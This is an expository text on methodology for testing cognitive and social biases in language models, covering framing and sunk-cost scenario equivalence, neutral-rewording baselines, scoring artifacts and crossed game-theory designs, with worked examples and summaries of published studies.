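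The experiment is inconclusive, partly because the explanations added new considerations. In the longer disease story, the sure option means choosing which 200 patients get the medicine. In the volcano story, it means that a ship leaves while 400 people are still inland. Readers who object to choosing who lives therefore have a strong reason to gamble under both wordings. Jou and colleagues accept that responsibility and ethics probably influenced the choices, but argue that they affected the general level of risk-taking and not the framing effect. However, a strong enough reason to gamble could outweigh any effect of the wording, and in the scenarios with lives at stake, few people who read the explanation took the sure option under either wording.

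David Mandel offers another version of the second reading, which the research blog Data Colada sets out. On this account, people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The sure program is then better under the gain wording than under the loss wording, so it makes sense to switch programs when the wording changes. Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 lives in a war zone, then asked how they had understood the number. Of those asked, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Because the question came after the choice, some may have picked the meaning that justified their choice.

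Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger tested whether filling in the missing half of the sure option removes the effect of gain or loss wording. They put each piece of information in an on-screen box that opened when the mouse pointer moved over it. With the usual incomplete description, 59% took the sure option under gain wording and 39% under loss wording. When an extra box gave the fate of the remaining people, the figures were 38% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third version, the extra boxes were empty, and 41% took the sure option under both wordings.

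The empty boxes contained no new facts about the outcome. If they alone removed the effect, many people could probably have worked out the missing half but hadn't thought to, which favours the first reading. However, only 79 people saw each of the last two versions, so the study could have missed a modest framing effect. In pilot studies by Jou and colleagues, a bare reminder that saving some people meant losing the others made little difference in the disease problem, which counts against that reading. A similar reminder did remove the effect in a problem about two successive gambles.

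Testers can avoid much of this dispute by deciding how to treat readers' beliefs. A test is flawed if its text allows a belief that would justify the shift. If the text rules that belief out and the bias trigger produces it anyway, the belief is part of the bias. For example, "Exactly 200 of the 600 people will be saved, and nothing else can help the others" still emphasizes saving but excludes both the "at least" meaning and a later rescue. If the shift persists with this wording, it is much harder to defend as reasonable. If it disappears, the tester still won't know whether ambiguity or inattention caused the original effect, because the longer sentence addresses both.

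### Familiar and abstract versions of a logic puzzle

The story is easier to separate from the structure in logic puzzles, because the correct answer does not depend on anyone's values. In the card selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every vowel is paired with an even number. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is E and 7, but many people miss the 7.

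Jou and colleagues recount that people do much better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the underage person, although these correspond exactly to the E and the 7. In Italy, a rule about the stamps on sealed letters also helped.

Two puzzles with the same logical form may involve different tasks. In the beer version, a reader can find the right answer by asking who might be breaking the law, without thinking about the form of the rule. In the abstract version, the question is whether a statement is true, and everyday experience helps little with that. So we can't conclude that people understand the logic and are merely put off by letters and numbers.

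*Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found similar effects in language models, which reasoned better about believable situations than about abstract or unrealistic ones in tests that included the card task. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the effect has to be measured again in a current model. Whatever its size, when a bias appears in an abstract scenario but not in a familiar one, the model may have reached the familiar answer by a method it could not use in the abstract scenario, such as applying a professional rule of thumb that it learned from many similar texts.

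### A procedure for checking equivalence

A tester can check a set of stories in five steps, before looking at any of the tested model's choices.

1. **Write the decision as a table.** Each option gets a column, and the rows give its costs, its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The table should contain no words from any story.
2. **List what each story adds.** The list includes facts in the text, facts that most readers would assume, and duties that come with the role, such as a doctor's duty to a patient.
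3. **Class each addition as irrelevant, relevant or disputed.** An irrelevant addition could not change a reasonable choice. A relevant one changes the value or the probability of an outcome. An addition is disputed if reasonable people disagree about whether it should count.
4. **Ask people and the model to restate the decision.** Their answers show which additions the tester has missed.
5. **Repair or drop the stories that fail.** A repair adds or removes a detail so that the story matches the table again.

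In the third step, the tester should also check whether each addition has the same weight in the control and the treatment. If it does, it may change how often people choose an option, but it gives them no reason to choose differently between the two versions. Additions whose weight changes with the bias trigger are a problem because they can shift the choices of a reader who has no bias.

Disputed additions are easy to overlook because they often have no place in a table of costs and outcomes. Medin and Bazerman mention students who imagined working in a restaurant and said they would rather get no tip than a tip of one cent. One cent is better than nothing in such a table, but the students saw it as an insult, whereas no tip might just mean that the customer forgot. A test that treated their preference as irrational would be relying on a table that leaves out the insult.

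For the restatement, each rater should read only one version of a story, so that nobody can guess what the tester is comparing. Raters first answer open questions about what the options are and what could happen under each. They then give numbers, such as the chance of success and how much would be lost by stopping. If readers of the treatment give different numbers from readers of the control, the trigger has changed more than it should, or the text has left something open. The tester can reread the text to see which. The second experiment by Jou and colleagues is a good model for this step, because they asked for a number that the problem implied but did not state. Asking for the stated numbers would have shown almost nothing, since nearly everyone could repeat them.

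A small group of raters can find common misreadings but not rare ones. If all of 20 raters restate a story correctly, up to about 14% of readers might still misunderstand it.

The model should restate the decision in a separate conversation from the one in which it chooses. Restating it in the same conversation could change the behaviour the test is meant to measure, since Kraishan's instruction to repeat every number before answering may have slightly reduced anchoring. A correct restatement shows that the model can extract the right decision from the text, but not that it relied on that decision when it chose.

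### Three stories about money already spent

A constructed test for the sunk-cost bias illustrates the procedure. People with this bias continue with something because of what they have already put into it, even though they can't get that back whatever they choose. The test offers a choice between continuing and switching, and the bias trigger is the amount already spent.

| | Continue | Switch |
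|---|---|---|
| Already spent, in both cases lost | 1 (control) or 9 (treatment) | 1 (control) or 9 (treatment) |
| Still to spend | 4 | 4 |
| Result | 50% chance of 10, otherwise nothing | 5 for certain |

Both options are worth 5 on average and cost the same from now on, so neither is a mistake. If readers have the bias, more of them will continue when 9 units are gone than when 1 is.

In the software story, a company has spent 1 or 9 million on an invoicing system. It can spend another 4 million either to finish the system, which has an even chance of working and saving 10 million, or to buy a ready-made one that will certainly save 5 million. In the medical story, a patient has taken a drug for 1 or 9 weeks. The patient can either take it for four more weeks, with an even chance of ten months without symptoms, or take another drug for four weeks, which will certainly bring five months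 without symptoms. In the public story, a town has spent 1 or 9 million on a bridge. It can spend another 4 million either on the bridge, with an even chance of a benefit worth 10 million, or on a ferry, which will certainly bring a benefit worth 5 million.

The numbers match the table in all three stories, but the stories also bring in other considerations.

| Story | Addition | Class | Larger after more spending? | Repair |
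|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The company's name and products | Irrelevant | No | None needed |
| Software | A nearly finished system seems more likely to work | Relevant | Yes | Reviewers who have examined all the work so far put the chance at 50% |
| Medical | Weeks without improvement suggest that the drug is failing | Relevant | Yes | The drug takes effect only at the end of the course, and this patient's chance is now 50% |
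| Medical | Stopping early might cause a relapse | Relevant | Possibly | Either drug can be stopped safely at any time |
| Bridge | Someone must remove the unfinished structure | Relevant | Yes | The builder will clear the site at its own expense |
| Bridge | The mayor promised voters a bridge | Disputed | Possibly | Leave the promise out, or test the story with and without it |

Even in the software story, which looks the most harmless, the amount spent also indicates how much of the work is done. With 4 million left to spend, the project is about 20% complete if 1 million has been spent and about 69% complete if 9 million has. A reader who expects late-stage projects to succeed more often will choose to continue more often in the treatment, and the original text does not make clear whether the even chance already takes progress into account.

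The bridge story can make a rational reader appear to have a sunk-cost bias. Suppose that removing the structure would cost the town 0.2 million in the control, where 1 million of work has been done, and 2 million in the treatment, where 9 million has been done. Switching is then worth 4.8 million in the control but only 3 million in the treatment, while continuing is worth 5 million in both. A reader who considers the removal cost has a good reason to favour the bridge more strongly in the treatment, without giving any weight to the money already spent.

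In the medical story, the problem works the other way. Suppose that the drug helps half of all patients, and that of the patients it helps, 10% feel better within a week and 80% within nine weeks. If this patient has felt nothing after one week, the chance that the drug will still help is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5} \approx 47\%$$

After nine weeks without improvement, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%$$

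Continuing is now worth about 1.7 months on average, against five months for the other drug. A sensible reader would therefore switch more often in the treatment condition, whereas a sunk-cost bias predicts less switching. A model with the bias might show no shift in this story because the effects of the bias and the evidence could cancel out.

These flaws could produce a misleading result even for a model that has no sunk-cost bias and interprets all three stories correctly. Suppose the share of "continue" answers rises by 30 points in the bridge story, falls by 30 in the medical story and stays the same in the software story. The average shift is zero, and the between-scenario spread is about 24 points. A tester who had not checked the stories might report that the model honours sunk costs in public works and overreacts against them in medicine.

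The repairs must appear word for word in both versions, and they should not comment on the trigger. "The money already spent is gone and should not affect the decision" would make the stories equivalent, but it would also give away the answer. Milder repairs can have some of the same effect, as the reminder about the two gambles did. Where possible, the tester should change the situation instead of explaining it. For example, the unfinished bridge could become an unfinished design for a bridge, so that abandoning the project would not require any demolition.

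Some stories will fail even after repair. If several raters still believe that a patient who has taken a drug for nine weeks should finish the course, the tester can drop the medical story or look for a treatment that patients don't have to finish. The tester should set the threshold for keeping a story in advance, for example that at least 18 of 20 raters for each version give the right chance of success and name no extra drawback to stopping. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to find fault only with the stories in which the bias did not appear.

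Dropping stories also narrows the conclusion. Medical and public decisions usually involve duties and side effects that are hard to remove, so a strict check will tend to leave stories about budgets and equipment. A tester studying medical decisions may do better to keep the disputed stories, report them separately, and state the disagreement. Repaired stories need another round of checks, because a model may react to the added wording even when the decision stays the same.

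## Measuring how far wording alone moves the answer

Adding a bias trigger to a prompt always changes the prompt's wording too. If the answers then shift, the model may have reacted to the trigger's meaning or to the change in wording. A bias test needs three comparisons to tell these two causes apart.

| Comparison | What changes | What a difference in the answers reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Nothing | Run-to-run variation |
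| Neutral rewordings | The phrasing, but not the meaning | Run-to-run variation and wording sensitivity |
| Control and treatment | The bias trigger | Both of these, plus any effect of the trigger itself |

A shift between control and treatment counts as evidence of bias only if it goes in the predicted direction and is larger than the shifts that come from repeating the same prompt or rewording it neutrally.

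Each rewording should appear in both the control and the treatment. Suppose a model reads the software story from the sunk-cost test in three wordings, each enough times for run-to-run variation to average out. These hypothetical figures show the share of answers that favour continuing.

| Wording | 1 million spent (control) | 9 million spent (treatment) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
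| Second | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| Third | 46% | 62% | 16 points |

Rewording alone moves the control by up to 12 points. The shift from control to treatment stays between 16 and 19 points when both use the same wording, because each wording raises or lowers both by about the same amount. Comparing the control in the second wording with the treatment in the first would give a shift of 6 points, and the opposite pairing would give 31. A 10-point shift in a single wording would be weak evidence of bias here, since a neutral rewording can move the answer that much.

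Wording doesn't always affect both versions equally, as the uneven framing gaps in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment showed. The tester should therefore report the shift for each wording as well as the average.

### Typos and reworded templates

Two early studies show where these comparisons came from. The models they tested are long out of date, so the studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

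Small changes to a survey question can shift people's answers in predictable ways. For example, people tend to agree with a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree". In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied five such changes to questions from American opinion surveys. For comparison, they also made three kinds of change known not to affect people's answers: random typos, swapped letters, and words with scrambled middles. They used 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each question from nine models.

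Every model's answers shifted significantly in response to some of the meaningless typos. Those of Llama 2 70B, the most human-like model, did so in the tests for three of the five biases. The significance test used the average signed change across questions, so the typos were moving answers in a consistent direction, and a consistent direction is not enough to show bias. The typos were a rough comparison, though, because scrambling most of the words in a question is a much bigger edit than reversing its options.

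In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of existing tests for social bias. One test checked whether a model that rates the emotional tone of sentences gave different ratings to sentences about men and women. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" became "She is feeling angry due to the situation". Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the verdict. A significant difference between men and women disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed direction in one.

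Another test measured the share of positive traits that a model associated more with men than with women. The share was 22% for sentences like "he is honest", 67% when the verb was "was", and 6% with "can be described as". But the reported 81% fall in one bias measure was only from 0.037 to 0.007 on a probability scale, and a verdict can change because a result barely crosses the threshold for significance. Some rewordings also changed the meaning slightly, since "was honest" may suggest that the person no longer is.

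### A neutral edit of the same size

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that the neutral rewording should change as much of the text as the trigger does. They gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home. Rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Comparing a trigger that changes much of the text with a light paraphrase would therefore make the effect of wording look like a bias, and a heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of a one-word trigger.

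For each description, the researchers measured how much of the text the trigger changed and had a language model reword about the same amount. In one case, switching the patient's sex changed a single token, so the neutral version only replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of an ache.

This comparison can change the conclusion of a study. On 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex should not matter, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when the sex changed and in 14.1% after a neutral edit of the same size. Without the second figure, the first would look like a serious gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.038).

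Repeating identical prompts would not have been a sufficient control. In a separate test on 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's sex, removed it, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. They tested each change on two models with three questions about care, giving 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the answers changed more than run-to-run variation could explain. Only two of those 14 changes were also significantly larger than the change from the neutral paraphrase, and both involved colourful language and the smaller model. But with only 100 descriptions, the test could have missed modest effects.

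Counting changed answers, like averaging unsigned scores, ignores the direction of the changes. If a trigger changes 15 of 100 answers from "refer the patient" to "don't refer", the referral rate falls by 15 points. A paraphrase that also changes 15 answers, eight one way and seven the other, moves the rate by only one point. A test for directional bias should therefore compare the signed shifts in the rate.

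In a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen3 models read biographies of professors and nurses and named the profession. Swapping the person's gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did. But the model's probabilities shifted in a clear direction. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would take an undecided model from 50% to about 38%. The models were rarely undecided, so few answers changed.

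If the trigger has no more effect than the paraphrase, the test has not found a bias, but there may still be one. A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, especially in a medical text, which would make the baseline too high. Language models that write paraphrases may also introduce their own biases. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) avoids both problems by leaving the test item unchanged and varying the text around it. It combines three headers, three sets of instructions and three closing texts in two orders, which gives 54 versions of each prompt. This method takes little work, but it can't show whether the model reacts to the wording of the story itself.

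### Five ways to ask for agreement

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measures how often neutral wording changes a model's answer to a question about a stereotype. It starts from 200 statements that express stereotypes, 20 for each of ten categories such as age, religion and disability. For the main dataset, Gan and colleagues presented each statement to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, through 401 templates that vary the task, the role the model plays, the source of the opinion and the tone. They also use the resulting 641,600 responses to compare ways of allocating a fixed number of answers.

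A separate experiment changed only the wording. Eight models answered yes or no to five versions of one question about each of 200 statements. The versions included "Do you agree with this statement?", "Is this a statement you agree with?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" They avoided words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would have made the question about facts or morals instead of agreement. In 274 of the 1,600 model-statement pairs (17.1%), the answer changed at least once across the five wordings.

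That figure includes run-to-run variation. To measure it, Gan and colleagues sent the same prompt three times for each of 320 pairs. The answer changed in 6.3% of those pairs, even though the models ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

This 6.3% is not directly comparable with the 17.1%, because five answers offer more chances for a disagreement than three. Suppose a model says yes to a prompt 95% of the time, whatever the wording. Three answers will include a disagreement about 14% of the time, and five answers about 23%. A tester who compared five wordings with three repeats would mistake that difference for sensitivity to wording.

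A fair comparison uses three wordings and three repeats for the same 320 pairs. The answer changed in 10.5% of pairs across three wordings, averaged over the ten ways to choose three from the five available, and in 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording. More than half of the apparent wording sensitivity would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

The remaining 4.25 points are uncertain. If we treat every pair as independent, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.5 points. If we account for the pairs coming from only eight models, it widens to between −0.5 and 9.0 points, which includes zero. In at least one model, answers varied more across repeats than across rewordings. The experiment therefore suggests that wording has a modest effect on average, but it doesn't show an effect in every model.

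Some of the effect may also come from a change in meaning. The sets of three that include "Taking the statement as written" average 11.6%, and those without it average 8.9%. This phrase may encourage a stricter reading. A model might agree with a loosely worded generalisation in ordinary conversation but reasonably reject it when asked to take it literally, because the question is slightly different.

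*BiAxisBias* measures how often a model goes along with a stereotype, but it doesn't compare a control with a treatment. Its results therefore show how much wording changes an answer, not how much it changes a scenario effect.

Changing the wording affected the models' scores more than their ranking. The share of stereotyped answers varied across wordings by 5 points in GPT-OSS 20B, the steadiest model, and by 14 points in Llama 3 70B. Under four of the wordings, at most one of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models was in a different order from the overall ranking. Under "Taking the statement as written", four pairs were in a different order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth place, while GPT-OSS 20B gave the fewest stereotyped answers under every wording.

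Changing the task format altered the models' ranking more. Gan and colleagues rewrote the 200 statements in the style of four existing benchmarks, and nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once between formats. For example, GPT-5.4 gave fewer stereotyped answers than Llama 3 70B (by 7 points) in questions about a described situation, but more (by 24 points) when the models had to pick the more natural of two sentences. Five of the nine reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, but others involve models with nearly equal scores.

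The formats test different things, so these reversals are not evidence of wording sensitivity. A model may rate a stereotyped sentence as more natural because many sentences in its training data resemble it, and still reject the claim the sentence makes. Because changing the format changes the decision, differences between formats belong with the equivalence checks, not in the wording baseline.

### An irrelevant sentence before the question

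A model's answer can also change when the question stays exactly the same and only the text before it differs. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested this with a pronoun task. The model had to choose "she" or "he" for the blank in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The blank refers to the customer, whose gender is unknown. There were 360 sentences, and each appeared in five contexts:

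- with nothing before it;
- after a sentence in which the technician is "she", such as "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair";
- after the same sentence with "he";
- after "The sky is blue";
- after "North is south".

The added sentences contain no information about the customer's gender. The five models were small and openly available, and the largest was GPT-OSS 20B.

When the sentence stood alone, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. After a sentence about the other person, these correlations mostly disappeared, and the models tended to repeat the pronoun they had just read. The sentences about the sky and north usually had much less effect. A tester who used only isolated sentences might therefore conclude that a model relies on gender stereotypes, although one more sentence can largely override them.

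Stereotypes may still have influenced the answers even though the correlation disappeared. If the added sentence pushes nearly all answers toward "she", little variation is left for stereotypes to explain. The models may also have matched the blank to the wrong person. When Kumar and colleagues asked whom the blank referred to, the models chose the right person only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If a model matches the blank to the technician, repeating the technician's pronoun is reasonable. The study didn't compare the models with people, who might also react to the added sentence.

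Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier pronoun merely nudges a preference that the model already has. They grouped the sentences into 180 pairs, with one sentence about each person, and put each sentence first in turn. Always repeating the earlier pronoun is a simple habit, which the test does not count as irreducible. But a model could repeat the pronoun when the technician's sentence comes first and pick the opposite pronoun when the customer's sentence does. If the first pronoun is "she" half the time, each person will be "she" half the time in both orders, but the two pronouns will match in one order and differ in the other. A fixed preference for each sentence plus a nudge from the context can't produce this pattern.

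The reported share of pairs with such an irreducible dependence on context ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4. In these cases, the model has no single underlying preference that a tester could measure and then correct for context, so the tester would have to measure its behaviour in each context separately.

The exact percentages need caution. A pair counts if it passes with either order of the two answer options, and for GPT-OSS 20B more than a quarter passed with "he" listed first but only 3% with "she" first. The printed formula is also a problem because it calculates the connection between the two pronouns by multiplying their separate averages, which means no pair could ever pass. The analysis code presumably uses the correct joint frequencies, but someone should check it. The finding that an added sentence shifts the answers does not depend on this formula.

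### Whether rigid scoring creates the sensitivity

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how testers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. Many benchmarks score answers rigidly, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options or by looking for an answer in one exact form. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, and a new prompt may change the phrasing without changing the answer.

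On one multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from the scoring than from a flaw in the models.

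That is a strong reason to distrust studies with rigid scoring, but it explains little of the results above. In the wording experiment by Gan and colleagues, the models answered yes or no in a labelled field, so the scorer had no synonyms to miss. In the pronoun task, more than 99.5% of replies were valid pronouns.

A steady accuracy score can also hide changes in individual answers, because a model may get different questions wrong under each template. When human raters checked the answers, Hua and colleagues found that only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 52%. The study did not rerun identical prompts, so some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, but lenient scoring did not remove them.

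Open-ended answers are harder to compare, because the scorer must recognise that "the USA" and "America" are the same. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, grouped equivalent answers before counting them. They gave four models 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice and looked for strong preferences, meaning answers that a model gave in more than 65% of 30 attempts. When they then made each request in 30 everyday situations, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted. For example, when asked for a random popular butterfly, Olmo 3 7B always said "monarch", and it still did so in 93% of the new situations, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of attempts, but in only 13% of the new situations.

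Synonyms can't explain a change from 42 to another number. But Vo and colleagues changed the situation as well as the wording, and people might also choose different numbers for a raffle ticket and a classroom exercise. Their result shows that many preferences depend on the prompt, but not how much of that dependence is due to wording.

A model judge is also less reliable when there is no correct answer to compare with, as in most bias tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two judges chose the better of two replies to ten questions. Rewording the judges' instructions changed the preferred reply in 5 of 20 cases. So a tester who replaces rigid scoring with a judge may only move the wording sensitivity from the tested model to the judge.

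Fixed answer fields avoid this problem but can change the answer. Gan and colleagues found that models' answers in a required format matched their answers in the original format in only 61.2% of comparable cases. When asked for both a choice and an explanation, models chose the stereotyped option without endorsing the stereotype in the explanation in 31.2% of responses, and did the reverse in 3.0%. Several of these tasks asked which sentence was more natural or coherent, so the choice and the explanation don't necessarily contradict each other. But a tester who reads only the choice will report much more bias than one who reads only the explanation.

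Scoring errors are most dangerous when they affect the control and the treatment differently. Suppose a model chooses the sure option in 60 of 100 replies under gain wording and in 60 of 100 under loss wording, so there is no framing effect. Under loss wording, half of those 60 replies begin with a warning that the scoring program can't parse, so it discards them. The sure option now makes up only 30 of the remaining 70 replies, or 43%, and the tester finds a 17-point framing effect that doesn't exist. To catch this, the tester should report the share of unreadable replies separately for control and treatment, and read a sample of them by hand.

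## Varying the decision and the story together

A model can answer the same way in every wording and every story even if its answers don't depend on the details of the decision. Suppose it takes the sure option 70% of the time in each of ten stories. That rate may depend on the numbers in the options, or the model may favour anything described as certain, whatever the numbers are. The tester has to change the numbers to find out which.

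In a crossed design, the tester chooses several decision structures and several cover stories, then writes a scenario for every combination. The results show whether the model's answers depend on the structure, the story, both or neither.

### Two games in two stories

Simple games suit this purpose because a few numbers define the whole decision. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one player's points.

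| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 10 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 2 | 2 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 10 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 |

The games are identical except that the 5 and the 10 are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. In the stag hunt, the best choice is to match the other player. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 2 + 8*q* points on average and defecting earns 3 + 2*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above one in six. A player who cares only about points therefore has much more reason to cooperate in the stag hunt.

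In a constructed example, two models play both games, once as a business meeting and once as a conversation between friends. These are their cooperation rates.

| | Business story | Friends story |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 30% |
| Model A, stag hunt | 60% | 70% |
| Model B, prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 80% |
| Model B, stag hunt | 25% | 85% |

The structure effect is the difference between the two games, averaged over the stories. For model A it is

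$$\frac{60 + 70}{2} - \frac{20 + 30}{2} = 40 \text{ points}$$

and for model B it is 55 − 50 = 5 points. The story effect is the difference between the two stories, averaged over the games. It is 50 − 40 = 10 points for model A and 82.5 − 22.5 = 60 points for model B. Model A mostly follows the game, and model B mostly follows the story.

The interaction measures whether the story matters more in one game than in the other. For model A, the friends story adds 10 points in both games, so the interaction is 10 − 10 = 0. For model B, it adds 60 points in both, so the interaction is also zero. A large interaction means the story effect depends on the game, so the averages can be misleading.

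A tester who used only the prisoner's dilemma would have seen that model B reacts strongly to the story, but could not have told whether model A follows the game. A model that cooperated 20% of the time in all four cells would have looked even better than model A in that test because its cooperation rate would not change with the story, even though it would be ignoring the payoffs.

The same check works in a bias test. In the sunk-cost test described earlier, continuing had a 50% chance of bringing 10 units and switching brought 5 for certain. The tester could add a version in which the chance is 20%, so that continuing is worth 2 units on average. With three stories, two probabilities of success and two amounts already spent, the design has twelve cells. A model that continues as often at 20% as at 50% is not using the odds, so the absence of a sunk-cost effect in its answers would be little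 evidence of good judgement.

### Results from retold games

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They crossed four games with five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, a negotiation about environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played each of the 20 combinations 300 times. The models are long out of date and had to answer almost immediately, but the results show what a crossed design can reveal.

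In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts. Their figures can be used to calculate the same three effects as in the constructed example.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, business | 8.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, friends | 32.3% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
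| Stag hunt, business | 16.7% | 81.7% | 56.7% |
| Stag hunt, friends | 33.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Structure effect (points) | 5 | 41 | 31 |
| Story effect (points) | 20 | 58 | 66 |
| Interaction (points) | 7 | 81 | 45 |

GPT-4's cooperation rate differed between the games by 82 points in the business story but by only 1 point in the friends story, so its structure effect of 41 points describes neither. Whether GPT-4 followed the payoffs depended on who the other player was. Part of this interaction is a ceiling effect, because a rate of 81.7% can rise by at most 18 points.

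The size of a story effect also depends on which stories are chosen. In this table, changing the story affects GPT-4's choices more than changing the game does. Lorè and Heydari found the opposite across all five stories, because only the friends story made GPT-4 cooperate in every game and its choices differed much less among the other four. A tester who picks the two most different stories will get a larger story effect than one who samples stories at random.

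Using four games also showed which part of the payoff structure GPT-4 was following, which two games would not have done. Apart from the friends story, it mostly cooperated when mutual cooperation had a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator, and mostly defected otherwise. It therefore treated the prisoner's dilemma much like snowdrift, where, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better reply to a defector. When asked for its reasons, GPT-4 tended to describe every game as a prisoner's dilemma.

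GPT-3.5 shows that a consistent model is not necessarily a good one. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues scored each model on how similar its choices were in the two stories, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-3.5 scored 0.97, LLaMa-2 0.73 and GPT-4 0.65. These scores include a deliberate adjustment that shrank all the differences by 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent because it rarely cooperated in either story. In the fourth game, prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, but GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in the business story and 43% in the friends story.

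The friends story may have changed the decision as well as the setting. When asked why it cooperated with a friend in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 gave the good of the friendship as its ultimate goal. In the business story, it described two profit-maximising firms. Someone who values a friendship can reasonably give up a few points in the game for it, so the two stories might well fail a check for structural equivalence. If so, part of the 58-point story effect is a sensible response to different goals.

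*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used far more stories but only one game. The stories varied in topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral. For each combination, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, without stating the payoffs as numbers. Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then played them. Each model was given every story twice, with the labels of the two options swapped.

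GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases and with enemies in 44%. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about global politics in the 21st century but in only 26% of those about sporting events. Here too, averaging hid a strong interaction. GPT-4o's average cooperation rate was 59% in both real and imaginary worlds, but for allies in the global politics of the fifth century, it fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. The rate must have risen for other combinations to make the averages equal.

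These differences are hard to interpret without a second game. GPT-4o may cooperate with allies because it expects them to cooperate in return, or because the word "ally" is associated with cooperation in its training data. The stories also may not all contain the same game. In one example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can each insist on strict loan conditions or offer flexible ones. If only the Fund is flexible, it gains a "short-term advantage in terms of influence", while joint strictness brings moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. A reader could reasonably prefer the second outcome, in which case the story is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But misreading the game doesn't fully explain the differences, because choices varied just as much when the models explicitly recognised it. Since the story generator takes the payoffs as an input, a tester could have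 it write the same kinds of story around the stag hunt and compare the two sets.

Stating the payoffs in the text also affects a model's choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios pushed models toward self-interested play. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models defected. Comparing Lorè and Heydari's cooperation rates with Robinson and Burden's is therefore risky. A tester who wants to study the effect of stated payoffs should vary whether the text includes them as a separate factor.

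A new story doesn't always change behaviour. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), groups of models played a game in which each player decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Retelling the game as a community project left the main patterns unchanged, and in one comparison the average contribution went from 18.71 to 18.79 out of 20 tokens. But the retold version ran only once, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

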